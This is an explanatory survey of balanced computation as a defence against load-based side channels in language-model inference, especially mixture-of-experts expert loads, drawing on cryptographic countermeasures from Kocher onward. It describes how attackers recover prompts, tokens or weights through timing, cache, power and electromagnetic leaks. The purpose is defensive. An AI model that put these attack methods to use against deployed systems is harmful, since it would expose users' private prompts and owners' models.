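# Balanced computation as a defence against load-based side channels in neural-network inference

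## What a load side channel is and what balancing means

Balanced computation is a defence against side-channel attacks. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as its running time, power draw or the memory addresses it reads, from which an observer can infer secret data. Balancing a program means writing it so that the work an observer can measure does not depend on the secret. Programmers mostly do this by adding dummy operations, whose results the program discards. Cryptographers adopted the idea in the 1990s to protect secret keys. Neural networks need a similar defence because many of them do different amounts of work for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, for example, sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks.

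The attacks date from the same decade. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) traces them to work on recovering cryptographic keys from smart cards and other small devices. The attacker records a trace, the series of measurements from one run, and works out which value of the secret fits it best. Sometimes this takes no statistics. Shi's *Privacy* describes a program that reads one memory location if a secret bit is 1 and another if it is 0, so anyone who sees the address learns the bit.

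A load side channel leaks information through how much work a program does, or through which part of the program does it. Many other leaks don't depend on load. For example, a chip's power draw varies slightly with the values it multiplies, even when the number of multiplications is fixed, and equalising the load does not remove that difference.

### Who can observe a computation

The most distant observer can see only network traffic. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) considers a passive attacker, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, who watches encrypted traffic between a user and a language model. It also considers an active attacker who controls part of the text sent to the model but sees only the timing of the answer. Both exploit methods that speed up easy text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several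 words ahead and the large model checks them all at once. When the draft is bad, the system has to go back, which slows the answer down. On open-source systems, these timing differences revealed the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding help, with more than 90% precision.

An ordinary customer can also be the observer. Some services keep the intermediate results for the start of a recent prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports measurements showing that this reuse makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner, and that it saves more time when the shared beginning is longer. A customer can therefore time their own requests to test whether someone else has sent a particular text.

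An attacker who can run a program on the same machine can observe much finer detail. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an unprivileged program that reconstructs text written by a language model running locally. The program fills part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory it shares with the model's software. It lets that software run, then times how long it takes to read its own data back. A slow read means the model's software has pushed that data out of the cache. Turning each output token into letters involves reading a particular table entry, so the pattern of slow reads narrows down the token. In a cloud, the equivalent attacker is another tenant of the same server. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes this setting, among others, for its attack on MoE models.

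Whoever runs the server may also be the adversary. Trusted execution environments are meant to protect against this by encrypting a program's memory in hardware so that the host cannot read it. But Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OTRO* that the encryption covers the contents of memory and leaves the addresses exposed. They describe an earlier attack, TDXRay, on Intel's version of the technology. It tracked which entries the software looked up while splitting a prompt into tokens, and rebuilt prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals while all the memory stayed encrypted.

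Finally, an attacker can use a physical probe. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues held a magnetic probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small Llama model. The oscilloscope showed the structure of the computation, down to the 16 main layers the model runs through for each token. The team also identified which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing, with 97.2% accuracy, from a step that does the same number of operations for every word, so equal load would not have stopped that part of the attack. Close contact may not always be necessary. *Kraken* (2026) includes a proof of concept in which electromagnetic leakage from an RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model was still observable in the far field, well beyond the reach of a contact probe. However, observing leakage is still far from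 recovering a prompt.

A defence that works against one of these observers may not work against another. If a program finishes early and waits until a fixed deadline before answering, a remote client sees no variation in its response time. But Kocher warned in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) that the change in power consumption when the real work ends may still be detectable.

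### The owner's secret and the user's secret

People attack neural networks to recover the model or the user's input. The model consists of its architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It belongs to the owner and stays fixed from run to run, while the input is new at each request. *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, distinguishes the owner's intellectual property from the end user's privacy. The same measurements can serve both purposes. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), the attack on small microcontrollers recovers the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the weights. A separate attack recovers each input from a single measurement when the attacker already knows the network.

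An attacker can keep collecting traces of a secret that does not change, such as a cipher key or a network's weights. In simulations without measurement noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key of AES, the standard cipher. Copying a simple eight-layer image network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 traces, copying an 11-layer one took 20,000, and even 200,000 were too few for a 21-layer one. A prompt usually runs only once, so an attacker who wants to read it has to record traces of known prompts in advance, train a classifier on them, and then apply it to the one trace the victim produces.

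The two secrets also require different kinds of balance. To hide an architecture, a defender has to make networks with different layers look alike, whereas hiding an input means making one network look alike on all its inputs. Achieving one is little evidence of achieving the other. Anyone could count the layers of the Llama model on the Raspberry Pi from a screen, yet those layers do the same number of operations for any input of a given length. The model's architecture was already public, as it is for every openly released model, so only the user had a secret to protect.

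### Tokens, experts and expert load

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the next. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the rest one token at a time, adding each new token to the context before computing the next. For a five-token answer, Alhalawani and colleagues saw one large block on the oscilloscope for prefill, followed by four repeating blocks for decoding.

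In a conventional, or dense, model, every token passes through the whole of every layer. An MoE model replaces some layers with a set of subnetworks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the main model in the MoEcho experiments, the router picks 6 of 64 experts per token in each such layer, which saves most of the arithmetic.

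The layer works as follows, in the formulation of Ding and colleagues. Token $t$ arrives as a list of numbers $u_t$. The router computes a score $\phi_i(u_t)$ for each expert $i$ and keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. This choice is the token's expert set, written as

$$S(i,t) = 1 \text{ if expert } i \text{ is among the top } k \text{ for token } t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

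(The MoEcho paper's own term is "expert sequence".) The scores of the chosen experts then become weights that add up to 1:

$$g(i,t) = \frac{\exp \phi_i(u_t)}{\sum_{j:\,S(j,t)=1} \exp \phi_j(u_t)}$$

Experts outside the set get weight zero. Each chosen expert $e_i$ processes the token, and the layer adds the weighted results to what came in:

$$h_t = u_t + \sum_i g(i,t)\, e_i(u_t)$$

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token, and $k$ is 2. The router picks experts 1 and 2, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and experts 3 and 4 do nothing. Some models convert the scores into weights before choosing experts instead of after. This changes the weights but not the choice of experts, which is what a load side channel exposes.

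Expert load is the number of tokens that each expert ends up with:

$$L(i) = \sum_t S(i,t)$$

The example used from here on is a prompt of 8 tokens entering a layer with 4 experts. Each token goes to 2 experts.

| | Token 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
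| Expert 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Expert 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is one token's expert set and contains two 1s. The loads are 7, 5, 3 and 1, which add up to 16, so an even split would give every expert 4 tokens. Expert 1 has seven times as many tokens to process as expert 4. If the software runs the experts one after another, as the DeepSeek code that Ding and colleagues studied does, an observer may be able to see that difference in the timing.

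The loads contain less information than the full table. Shuffling the tokens reorders the columns without changing the loads, and of the 1,679,616 ways to assign two experts to each of eight tokens, 1,288 produce these loads. During prefill, an observer can often get only the load, because the software groups the tokens by expert before running the experts. When a single request is being decoded, the layer processes only one new token at a time, so $L(i)$ equals $S(i,t)$ and an observer can read the token's expert set directly from the load.

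Loads, the number of tokens sent to each expert, can alone hint at what kind of text came in, because experts specialise. In *CryptoMoE*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that experts 3 and 60 in the tenth layer of one DeepSeek model were especially busy on mathematical problems, while ordinary reading tasks spread their tokens evenly across experts.

### Exact and approximate balance

The strict definition of balance comes from work on hidden memory access. Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995), in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, called a machine oblivious if the sequence of memory locations it accesses is equivalent for any two inputs with the same running time. Shi gives a version that allows for randomness: for any two sequences of requests of the same length, the accesses that the server observes must be identically distributed. Put "trace" in place of "accesses"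 and the definition carries over to any side channel. A computation is exactly balanced if, for every two secrets $x_0$ and $x_1$ of the same length,

$$\text{Trace}(x_0) \text{ and } \text{Trace}(x_1) \text{ have the same distribution.}$$

The traces may vary from run to run, as long as the variation is independent of the secret. In the four-expert example, running all four experts on all eight tokens would meet this condition for expert load, because the loads would be 8, 8, 8 and 8 for every prompt.

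If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, however many independent runs it is given. But this guarantee doesn't hide length, which Lee and colleagues accept for prompts, suggesting that requests be sorted into length brackets. It also covers only the trace named in the definition, so a layer with exactly balanced token counts may still vary in running time or power use.

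Approximate balance requires only that the traces for different secrets overlap enough to defeat a given attack. *CacheSolidarity* measures the overlap as the shared area under two timing curves. Other papers train a classifier and report its accuracy, or run a statistical test, usually Welch's $t$. This is the difference between two average measurements divided by the standard error of that difference, and by convention a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a detectable leak.

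The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so for a fixed real difference, $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces. A program that passes comfortably with a score of 3 on 100 traces per secret can be expected to score about 6 on 400, even though the program hasn't changed. The test also compares only averages, so it can miss a leak. If expert 1 always gets 5 tokens from prompts on one topic, and either 3 or 7, equally often, from prompts on another, both averages are 5 and $t$ stays near zero, even though a single observation reveals the topic.

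Kocher made the same point about noise. An attack that needs 1,000 measurements when timings vary by 10 milliseconds needs roughly 10 million once the defender adds random delays that vary by a second. The attacker's work grows ten-thousandfold for a hundredfold increase in noise, but cryptographers usually want a much larger margin than 10 million. Noise protects a prompt that runs only once better than it protects a key, because the attacker cannot average over repeated runs of the prompt. But the attacker can still collect more training data or build a better decoder. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 63.1% of tokens from their expert sets with a simple network that processes one token at a time, and 91.2% with a decoder that processes 32 tokens together. A defender who had measured the leak with the simple network would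 have badly underestimated it.

A claim of approximate balance always concerns a particular attack. After Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that packet sizes and timings can reveal the topic of an encrypted chat, several providers changed their services. OpenAI and Microsoft padded responses with random text. Microsoft tested its own fix and judged that the attack no longer posed a practical risk. That may well be right for the attack it tested, but Microsoft had also found, on one model, that the attack kept improving as the training set grew.

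*CipherGenome* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system for running an MoE model on encrypted genetic data. Using only the number of tokens each expert received, a classifier picked the right source genome out of 16 groups of organisms 54.9% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. Partial padding reduced its accuracy to 25.0%, still four times chance, while sending slightly less data than the unprotected mode. Full padding removed the channel entirely but used 2.71 times the resources.

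## Equal work as a countermeasure in cryptography and hardware since 1996

Kocher published the first timing attacks on cryptographic keys in 1996, and the same paper gave the obvious defence of making every operation take exactly the same time. He expected this to be hard because compilers, memory caches and processor instructions all introduce timing variations that a programmer doesn't control. Later attacks exploited each of these sources.

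### The 1996 attack and the always-multiply version

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used public-key systems, raise a number $y$ to a secret power $x$ and keep only the remainder after dividing by a public number $n$. Multiplying $y$ by itself $x$ times would take too long because $x$ is hundreds of bits long, so programs use square-and-multiply, which goes through the bits of $x$ from left to right. For every bit after the leading one, the program squares its running result. If the bit is 1, it also multiplies by $y$. The balanced version, always-multiply, does the multiplication for every bit and throws away the result when the bit is 0. The two methods compare as follows for the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary.

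| Bit | Square-and-multiply | Always-multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (leading) | start with $y$ | start with $y$ |
| 1 | square to $y^2$, multiply to $y^3$ | square to $y^2$, multiply to $y^3$ |
| 0 | square to $y^6$ | square to $y^6$, multiply to $y^7$, discard $y^7$ |
| 1 | square to $y^{12}$, multiply to $y^{13}$ | square to $y^{12}$, multiply to $y^{13}$ |
| Total | 3 squarings, 2 multiplications | 3 squarings, 3 multiplications |

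In the unbalanced version, an attacker who can tell a squaring from a multiplication in a power trace sees "square, multiply, square, square, multiply" and recovers the bits 1, 0, 1. An attacker who sees only the total time seems to learn at most how many of the bits are 1.

Kocher showed that total times can reveal the whole exponent. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. An attacker who knows $y$ and has worked out the first few bits can guess the next one, then calculate which numbers the device would multiply and how long that should take. They subtract the predicted time from each measured total. The remaining times vary less if the guess is correct, because the subtraction removes a real source of variation, and more if it is wrong, because the subtracted time is unrelated. The attacker then uses the same measurements to find the next bit.

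On a 120 MHz Pentium, one multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds, and the whole exponentiation had a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. The signal is small, but Kocher calculated that 250 timings would be enough to tell a right guess for a bit from a wrong one 84% of the time, and the method did slightly better in his test. The attacker can also detect a wrong guess and go back to correct it, because all later predictions fail.

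The always-multiply version is slower. Joye and Yen (2003), in *The Montgomery Powering Ladder*, put the average at 2 operations per bit, against 1.5 for square-and-multiply, which skips the multiplication for the half of a random exponent's bits that are 0. They also estimate that an optimised squaring takes about 0.8 times as long as a multiplication, so the running time rises by 38%, from about 1.3 to 1.8 multiplications per bit.

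The program now performs the same number of operations whatever the bits of the secret, but its running time can still vary, as Kocher noted in a parenthesis. The time for each squaring depends on the number being squared, which depends on the earlier bits of the secret. After the first three bits, the program squares $y^6$ if the secret is 1101 and $y^7$ if it is 1111. The running time would be fixed only if every operation took as long as the slowest one.

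Kocher preferred a different defence, blinding. The device multiplies $y$ by a random number before the exponentiation and cancels the effect afterwards. The work stays unequal, but the attacker no longer knows which numbers the device is multiplying, so can't predict how long the multiplications will take. Blinding adds two multiplications and two squarings. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, showed that blinding slows the leak but that the attacker still eventually obtains all the information.

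### Coron's dummy additions

By the late 1990s, attackers were also measuring the power consumption of smart cards. In *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis for Elliptic Curve Cryptosystems*, Coron (1999) studied cards that use elliptic curves, where the basic operation is adding two points on a curve instead of multiplying two numbers. The card computes the sum of $d$ copies of a point $P$, where $d$ is a secret number. It uses double-and-add, which is square-and-multiply with doubling in place of squaring and addition in place of multiplication.

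Coron's balanced version, double-and-add-always, computes both possible results for every bit and then keeps one:

$$Q_0 \leftarrow 2Q_0, \qquad Q_1 \leftarrow Q_0 + P, \qquad Q_0 \leftarrow Q_{d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the current bit of the secret. The card performs one doubling and one addition for every bit, without branching on the secret. This stops simple power analysis, in which the attacker reads the sequence of operations from a single trace.

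In the same paper, Coron broke this version with differential power analysis, which compares many traces. Suppose the attacker wants the second bit of $d$. In the next round, the card computes $4P$ if that bit is 0 and $6P$ if it is 1, in which case it never computes $4P$. The attacker feeds in many known points and calculates one chosen bit of $4P$ for each. They sort the traces into two piles by that bit and subtract one pile's average from the other's. If the card computed $4P$, the difference has a spike at the moment the card handled it. If the difference is flat, the second bit of $d$ is 1. Coron published only simulated curves, to avoid identifying commercial products, but the attack doesn't depend on the details of a card and works against any algorithm that follows a fixed sequence of additions.

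The attack works only if $d$ stays the same across runs. It fails against ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, because the card picks a fresh exponent for every signature. Coron's countermeasures therefore add randomness to the balanced version. The card can add to $d$ a random multiple of the number of points on the curve, which changes all the bits of $d$ but not the answer. It can also add a secret random point to $P$, or rescale the coordinates of $P$ by a random factor.

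### How faults expose dummy operations

A dummy operation has no effect on the result, so an attacker who can disturb the device can identify it by causing a brief fault, for instance with a voltage spike, and watching whether the answer is still correct. Yen and Joye (2000) described the principle of this attack, which became known as a safe-error attack, in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*. It doesn't help if the device checks its result and refuses to output errors, because the refusal gives the attacker the same information as a wrong answer.

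Yen and Joye's attack corrupted memory, which requires precise control over where and when the fault lands. *A Countermeasure Against One Physical Cryptanalysis May Benefit Another Attack* (Yen, Kim and colleagues, 2001) describes an easier attack aimed directly at balanced exponentiation. The attacker causes a random computing error of any kind during the multiplication for one bit. In the example of exponent 13, an error in computing $y^7$ leaves the answer at $y^{13}$ because the device discards $y^7$, so the attacker knows that this bit is 0. An error in either of the other two multiplications changes the answer and reveals a 1.

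Each fault yields only one bit, and randomising the exponent between runs makes the attack much harder. But balancing had helped the attacker because, as Joye and Yen explain, a device's perfectly regular pace makes it easier to find exactly when the targeted multiplication happens.

### The Montgomery ladder

Dummy operations are one way to repeat the same pattern for every bit. Brier and Joye (2002), in *Weierstraß Elliptic Curves and Side-Channel Attacks*, list two others: describing the curve with different equations, or choosing an algorithm that is already regular. The Montgomery ladder is such an algorithm. Peter Montgomery devised it to speed up elliptic-curve arithmetic, and Joye and Yen analysed it as a defence for exponentiation in general.

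The ladder keeps two numbers, $R_0$ and $R_1$, and maintains the relation $R_1 = R_0 \cdot y$ throughout. For each bit it multiplies the two together and squares one of them. If the bit is 1, the product goes into $R_0$ and the ladder squares $R_1$. If the bit is 0, the product goes into $R_1$ and the ladder squares $R_0$. With the exponent 13:

| Bit | Product | Square | $R_0$ afterwards | $R_1$ afterwards |
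|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $1$ | $y$ |
| 1 | $1 \cdot y = y$ | $(y)^2 = y^2$ | $y$ | $y^2$ |
| 1 | $y \cdot y^2 = y^3$ | $(y^2)^2 = y^4$ | $y^3$ | $y^4$ |
| 0 | $y^3 \cdot y^4 = y^7$ | $(y^3)^2 = y^6$ | $y^6$ | $y^7$ |
| 1 | $y^6 \cdot y^7 = y^{13}$ | $(y^7)^2 = y^{14}$ | $y^{13}$ | $y^{14}$ |

The always-multiply version computes $y^7$ and discards it, whereas the ladder uses $y^7$ in the next step to compute $y^{13}$, so a fault in computing it makes the ladder's answer wrong. Only the final value of $R_1$, here $y^{14}$, goes unused. A fault in the last step could therefore still reveal the last bit, but RSA secret exponents are always odd, so an attacker already knows that bit.

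The ladder performs two operations per bit, as always multiplying does, but it can be faster. The two operations don't depend on each other, so a device with two arithmetic units can run them in parallel and nearly halve the time. They also share an input, which some hardware can exploit for a gain of about a third. On elliptic curves, the ladder can work with only one of a point's two coordinates, and Joye and Yen found that in this case it is faster than the classical unbalanced methods.

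The ladder is still vulnerable to Coron's differential analysis, as is double-and-add-always, and its basic form is also vulnerable to the memory faults of Yen and Joye. A multiplication routine reads one of its inputs block by block, and an attacker can corrupt a block after the routine has read it. If the routine then writes the product over that input, the error disappears. In the basic ladder, this happens for only one value of the bit. Joye and Yen removed the difference by changing the order of the inputs. More recently, Richmond's *Interleaved Ladders* set out a formal framework for a wider class of algorithms with the ladder's security properties.

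### Constant-time code

Coron's loop has another weakness, because its last step picks $Q_0$ or $Q_1$ by using the secret bit as a memory address. A smart card of the time would not have exposed this, since every address takes equally long to read on a simple processor without a cache. *SoK: The Constant Time Model* (Brumley, 2026) describes a security model from 2004–2005 that allowed such lookups and required only that the sequence of instructions be independent of the secret. The model failed almost immediately on processors with caches, where attacks in 2005 by Bernstein, by Osvik and colleagues, and by Percival recovered AES and RSA keys by detecting which table entries a program had read.

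A stricter rule followed, known as constant-time programming. Branches, memory addresses and the operands of variable-time instructions must not depend on secrets. Making both sides of a branch do equal work isn't enough, because processors predict which way a branch will go, and a spy program on the same processor can detect the prediction. One such attack extracted almost all the bits of an RSA key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Despite the name, constant-time code may take longer for a longer message, because the rule only forbids dependence on secrets.

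To choose between two values $a$ and $b$ with a secret bit $s$, a constant-time program computes both and combines them:

$$r = s \cdot a + (1 - s) \cdot b$$

To look up entry $s$ in a table $T$ with equal work for every $s$, a program reads every entry, multiplies the wanted one by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the products. Programmers usually do this with bit masks instead of multiplication. A four-entry table needs four reads instead of one, and a 256-entry table needs 256.

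Because of these drawbacks, developers have repeatedly tried to relax the rule. In 2005, Intel contributed code to OpenSSL in which secret-dependent addresses could vary within a cache line, the smallest block that a cache loads. Attacks known at the time could only tell one line from another. All three of the 2005 attack papers had warned against this. An attack called CacheBleed eventually recovered an RSA key from that code by exploiting delays that occur when two programs need the same part of a cache line at once. In Brumley's comparison, attackers have eventually exploited every relaxation of the traditional model. OpenSSL has instead narrowed its security policy, which since 2019 has excluded attacks that require access to the same physical machine.

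Code that follows the rule can lose the property when a compiler translates it. Microsoft's 2015 compiler inserted a shortcut into constant-time code for Curve25519, a common elliptic curve, for multiplying by a constant whose upper half was zero. The shortcut branched on secret data, and researchers worked out how to recover the whole key from it. Clang, another compiler, turned a branch-free selection in the reference code for ML-KEM, a new encryption standard, back into a branch. Tools that inspect source code correctly reported the source as constant-time. LLVM, the framework on which Clang is built, has recently gained annotations that preserve some, but not all, constant-time properties, and programmers have to opt in to them.

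The time a single instruction takes can also depend on its operands. Multiplication on older 32-bit ARM chips took between 2 and 5 clock cycles, depending on how many leading zero bytes an operand had. The KyberSlash attack exploited the varying time of an integer division by a small constant. Many implementations of Kyber, the scheme behind ML-KEM, relied on the compiler to replace this division with multiplications and shifts, but some compilers left the division in place under certain settings.

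Leaks also occur outside the code that programmers have protected. Several major libraries decoded private-key files by using each character as a table index, and an attacker who observed a single load could recover part of an RSA key, no matter how well the arithmetic was balanced. Brumley found a related leak in how OpenSSL and Google's BoringSSL load elliptic-curve keys. The signal was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL, whose stated threat model is stricter. The tokeniser attacks described earlier are similar, since the tokeniser is outside the neural network itself.

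### Testing for leaks

Since the source code can't settle the matter, developers measure the compiled program. A tool called dudect runs it on two classes of input, records the clock cycles for each run and applies a statistical test to the two sets of timings. With Welch's $t$ and the usual threshold of 4.5, the number of runs needed follows from the size of the leak. If the true difference in average time is $\delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, each class needs about

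$$n = 2\left(\frac{4.5\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. A difference of one cycle in noise of 100 cycles takes 405,000 runs per class to detect, and half a cycle takes four times as many. A pass after 10,000 runs therefore rules out only leaks of more than about six cycles. Brumley notes that subtle violations may need millions of measurements, and that dudect can't locate the leak it detects.

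TIMECOP marks the secret as uninitialised memory and runs the program under Valgrind, a debugging tool that reports any branch or memory address that depends on uninitialised data. This identifies the exact line of code without statistics. The original version checked only branches and addresses, so it would have missed the division in KyberSlash.

### Hertzbleed and GoFetch

Even correctly compiled constant-time code relies on assumptions about the processor, and two attacks showed that modern processors break them. One of them, Hertzbleed, published in 2022, exploits the way Intel and AMD processors adjust their clock speed to stay within a power limit. Because power consumption depends slightly on the values a program processes, some values lower the clock speed, and the same number of clock cycles takes longer. The attack extracted keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, an experimental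 key-exchange scheme, by timing a server's replies, without a probe to measure power.

GoFetch (2024) exploits a component of Apple's M-series processors that loads data into the cache before a program requests it. This prefetcher examines values in memory, and when one looks like an address, it loads whatever is stored there. A constant-time program never uses a secret as an address, but the prefetcher may do so. The attacker sends inputs chosen so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right, and then checks the cache from another program on the same machine. The attack worked against constant-time implementations of both older and post-quantum cryptography.

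### Equal switching in hardware

Hertzbleed exploits power consumption that varies with the data, and hardware designers had tried to remove that variation at its source almost two decades earlier. In standard chips, a logic gate draws almost no current from the supply unless its output rises from 0 to 1, so its power consumption depends on the data.

Dual-rail logic represents each bit with two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite. Every clock cycle starts by resetting both wires to 0. Then the first wire rises if the bit is 1, and the second rises if it is 0. In 2004, Tiri and Verbauwhede showed in *A Logic Level Design Methodology for a Secure DPA Resistant ASIC* how to build this from ordinary components, in a style they named wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL). They pair each AND gate with an OR gate that receives the opposite inputs. If the AND gate receives 1 and 0,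 it outputs 0, while the OR gate receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1. If the AND gate receives two 1s, it outputs 1 and the OR gate outputs 0. Exactly one gate in the pair switches, whatever the inputs. To invert a bit, the designer swaps its two wires.

The reset does not need a separate signal to every gate. An AND or OR gate outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, so zeros fed in at one end spread through the circuit in a wave. This works only if the circuit contains no true inverters, which would turn the 0 into a 1 and stop the wave.

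The reset takes up half the cycles, so the data rate halves. Circuits for three ciphers grew by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6. In a simulated test circuit, power use rose 3.5-fold, while the relative variation in energy from cycle to cycle fell about 52-fold. The overhead may be lower on reprogrammable chips, where Tiri (2004) reported a secure AES design with 50% more delay and 90% more logic slices than the unprotected one.

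The simulation left out the electrical effects of the wiring, so a fabricated chip was a fairer test. In *Prototype IC with WDDL and Differential Routing*, Tiri, Hwang and colleagues put two AES circuits on one chip, one ordinary and one using WDDL with each pair of wires laid side by side.

| | Ordinary circuit | WDDL circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.79 mm² | 2.45 mm² |
| Power at 50 MHz | 54 mW | 200 mW |
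| Maximum throughput | 3.84 Gb/s | 0.99 Gb/s |
| Key bytes recovered | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Average measurements per recovered byte | 2,133 | 255,391 |

The team stopped at 1.5 million measurements and called the attack practically infeasible, arguing that most systems change their key before using it that often. That judgement seems generous, because their own equipment took up to 400 measurements a second, so 1.5 million took little more than an hour. Five missing bytes (40 bits) leave about a trillion possible keys, and an attacker who can tell which bytes the measurements have determined could try them all.

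The remaining leak came largely from the wiring. A longer wire, or one closer to its neighbours, needs more charge to rise to 1. Exactly one wire of each pair rises, but if the two wires differ, the power still depends on which one it is. For some key bytes, the team found that power fell as more bits changed, which meant that the wires for the opposite values carried the heavier load. The five key bytes that survived the attack were those whose wires happened to match almost perfectly.

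Suzuki and Saeki, in *Security Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures Using Dual-Rail Pre-charge Logic Style*, examined a second leak, which better wiring can't fully remove. The inputs to a gate rarely arrive at the same moment, because they have passed through different numbers of earlier gates. Suppose input $a$ arrives before input $b$. If $a$ is 0, its opposite is 1, and the OR gate of the pair switches at once. If $a$ is 1, neither gate can switch until $b$ arrives. One gate switches in either case, but the time at which it switches reveals $a$. This effect is called early evaluation. Suzuki and Saeki also tested MDPL, an improved style that combines the signals with random bits. The random bits hid the differences in wiring, but the timing leak remained in at least one phase of the cycle for every order in which the signals could arrive. Logic styles that wait for all inputs before switching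 resist power analysis much better than WDDL.

### Hiding which address a program reads

Equal work hides how much a program does, but not which memory addresses it accesses. A program that reads exactly one record per request has an equal load every time, yet anyone who sees the addresses can still learn which record each user wanted. Reading every record on each request, as in a constant-time table lookup, would hide this, but the work grows with the size of the table.

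Oblivious RAM (ORAM) achieves the same result with far fewer reads by moving data after each one. Path ORAM, a common design, arranges memory as a binary tree, assigns each record to a random leaf and keeps the record somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read a record, the program looks up its leaf in a private list and fetches the whole path. It then assigns the record to a new random leaf, re-encrypts the path and writes it back. The observer sees a series of random paths and cannot distinguish two requests for the same record from requests for two different ones, because the record's leaf is reassigned after each request.

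With 1,024 leaves, a path has 11 nodes. If each node holds four records, a request reads 44 records and writes 44 back, while an unprotected program reads one and a full scan reads 1,024. The private list also takes up space, and a program with little secure memory has to store it in a second, smaller ORAM. Goldreich and Ostrovsky, who gave the definition of obliviousness used earlier, showed that an ORAM's slowdown can be polynomial in the logarithm of the memory size, and proved that it must be at least logarithmic.

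ORAM doesn't hide the number of requests. A program that makes seven requests for one secret and three for another still leaks, so it needs dummy requests too.

### Rounding running times up

Bucketing makes different secrets harder to distinguish, whereas the methods above all try to make them indistinguishable. A system that uses bucketing releases its answers only at fixed times. If a calculation takes anywhere from 3 to 97 milliseconds and the system answers only after 25, 50, 75 or 100 milliseconds, an observer of its response times sees one of four values. A separate program can delay the answers, so nobody has to rewrite the calculation. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, made bucketing the basis of a defence with a provable limit on the leak.

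The limit for a single observation comes from counting. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely secrets and $N$ possible observations. The attacker can prepare at most one best guess for each observation, so at most $N$ of the $M$ secrets can ever be guessed correctly on the first try. Without the observation, the attacker would be right for one secret in $M$. The chance of success therefore rises at most $N$-fold, which amounts to

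$$\text{leakage per observation} \le \log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

One observation leaks at most 2 bits with four buckets, and nothing with a single bucket. But the attacker can observe repeatedly, and with $N$ buckets, $n$ observations could leak up to $n \log_2 N$ bits. With four buckets, this limit reaches the length of a 128-bit key after 64 observations, so bucketing alone doesn't protect a key that stays in use.

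Blinding improves this dramatically. If the attacker doesn't know the inputs, and each run uses a fresh random one, the order of the observations carries no information. Only the tally matters, meaning how many answers fell into each bucket. There are at most $(n+1)^{N-1}$ possible tallies, so the total leakage is at most

$$(N-1)\log_2(n+1) \text{ bits.}$$

For a million observations, this is about 60 bits instead of 2 million with four buckets, and about 20 bits with two. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) proved that a semantically secure public-key system remains so under timing attacks if its implementation uses both blinding and bucketing. Semantic security means that ciphertexts give an efficient attacker no usable information about the message.

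Real systems don't release their answers exactly at bucket boundaries. According to *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems*, this imprecision makes bucketing less effective than the theory predicts, though it still reduces the leak significantly.

### From cryptographic keys to neural networks

A network's weights stay fixed, like a smart card's key, so even with balanced operations they would remain open to the kind of statistical attack Coron used if the attacker can measure power. A prompt is more like the fresh exponent in an ECDSA signature, so hiding the visible sequence of operations removes much more of what an attacker could use.

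However, equal work adds far more computation to an MoE layer than to square-and-multiply. Always multiplying adds a third to the number of operations, because square-and-multiply skips only a quarter of them. Running every expert and giving the unselected ones zero weight is the same calculation as a constant-time table lookup, but it multiplies the expert arithmetic by almost 11 if the router selects 6 of 64 experts. The Montgomery ladder avoids waste because the next step uses both of its results, whereas an unselected expert's output is wasted unless the developers retrain the model to include it.

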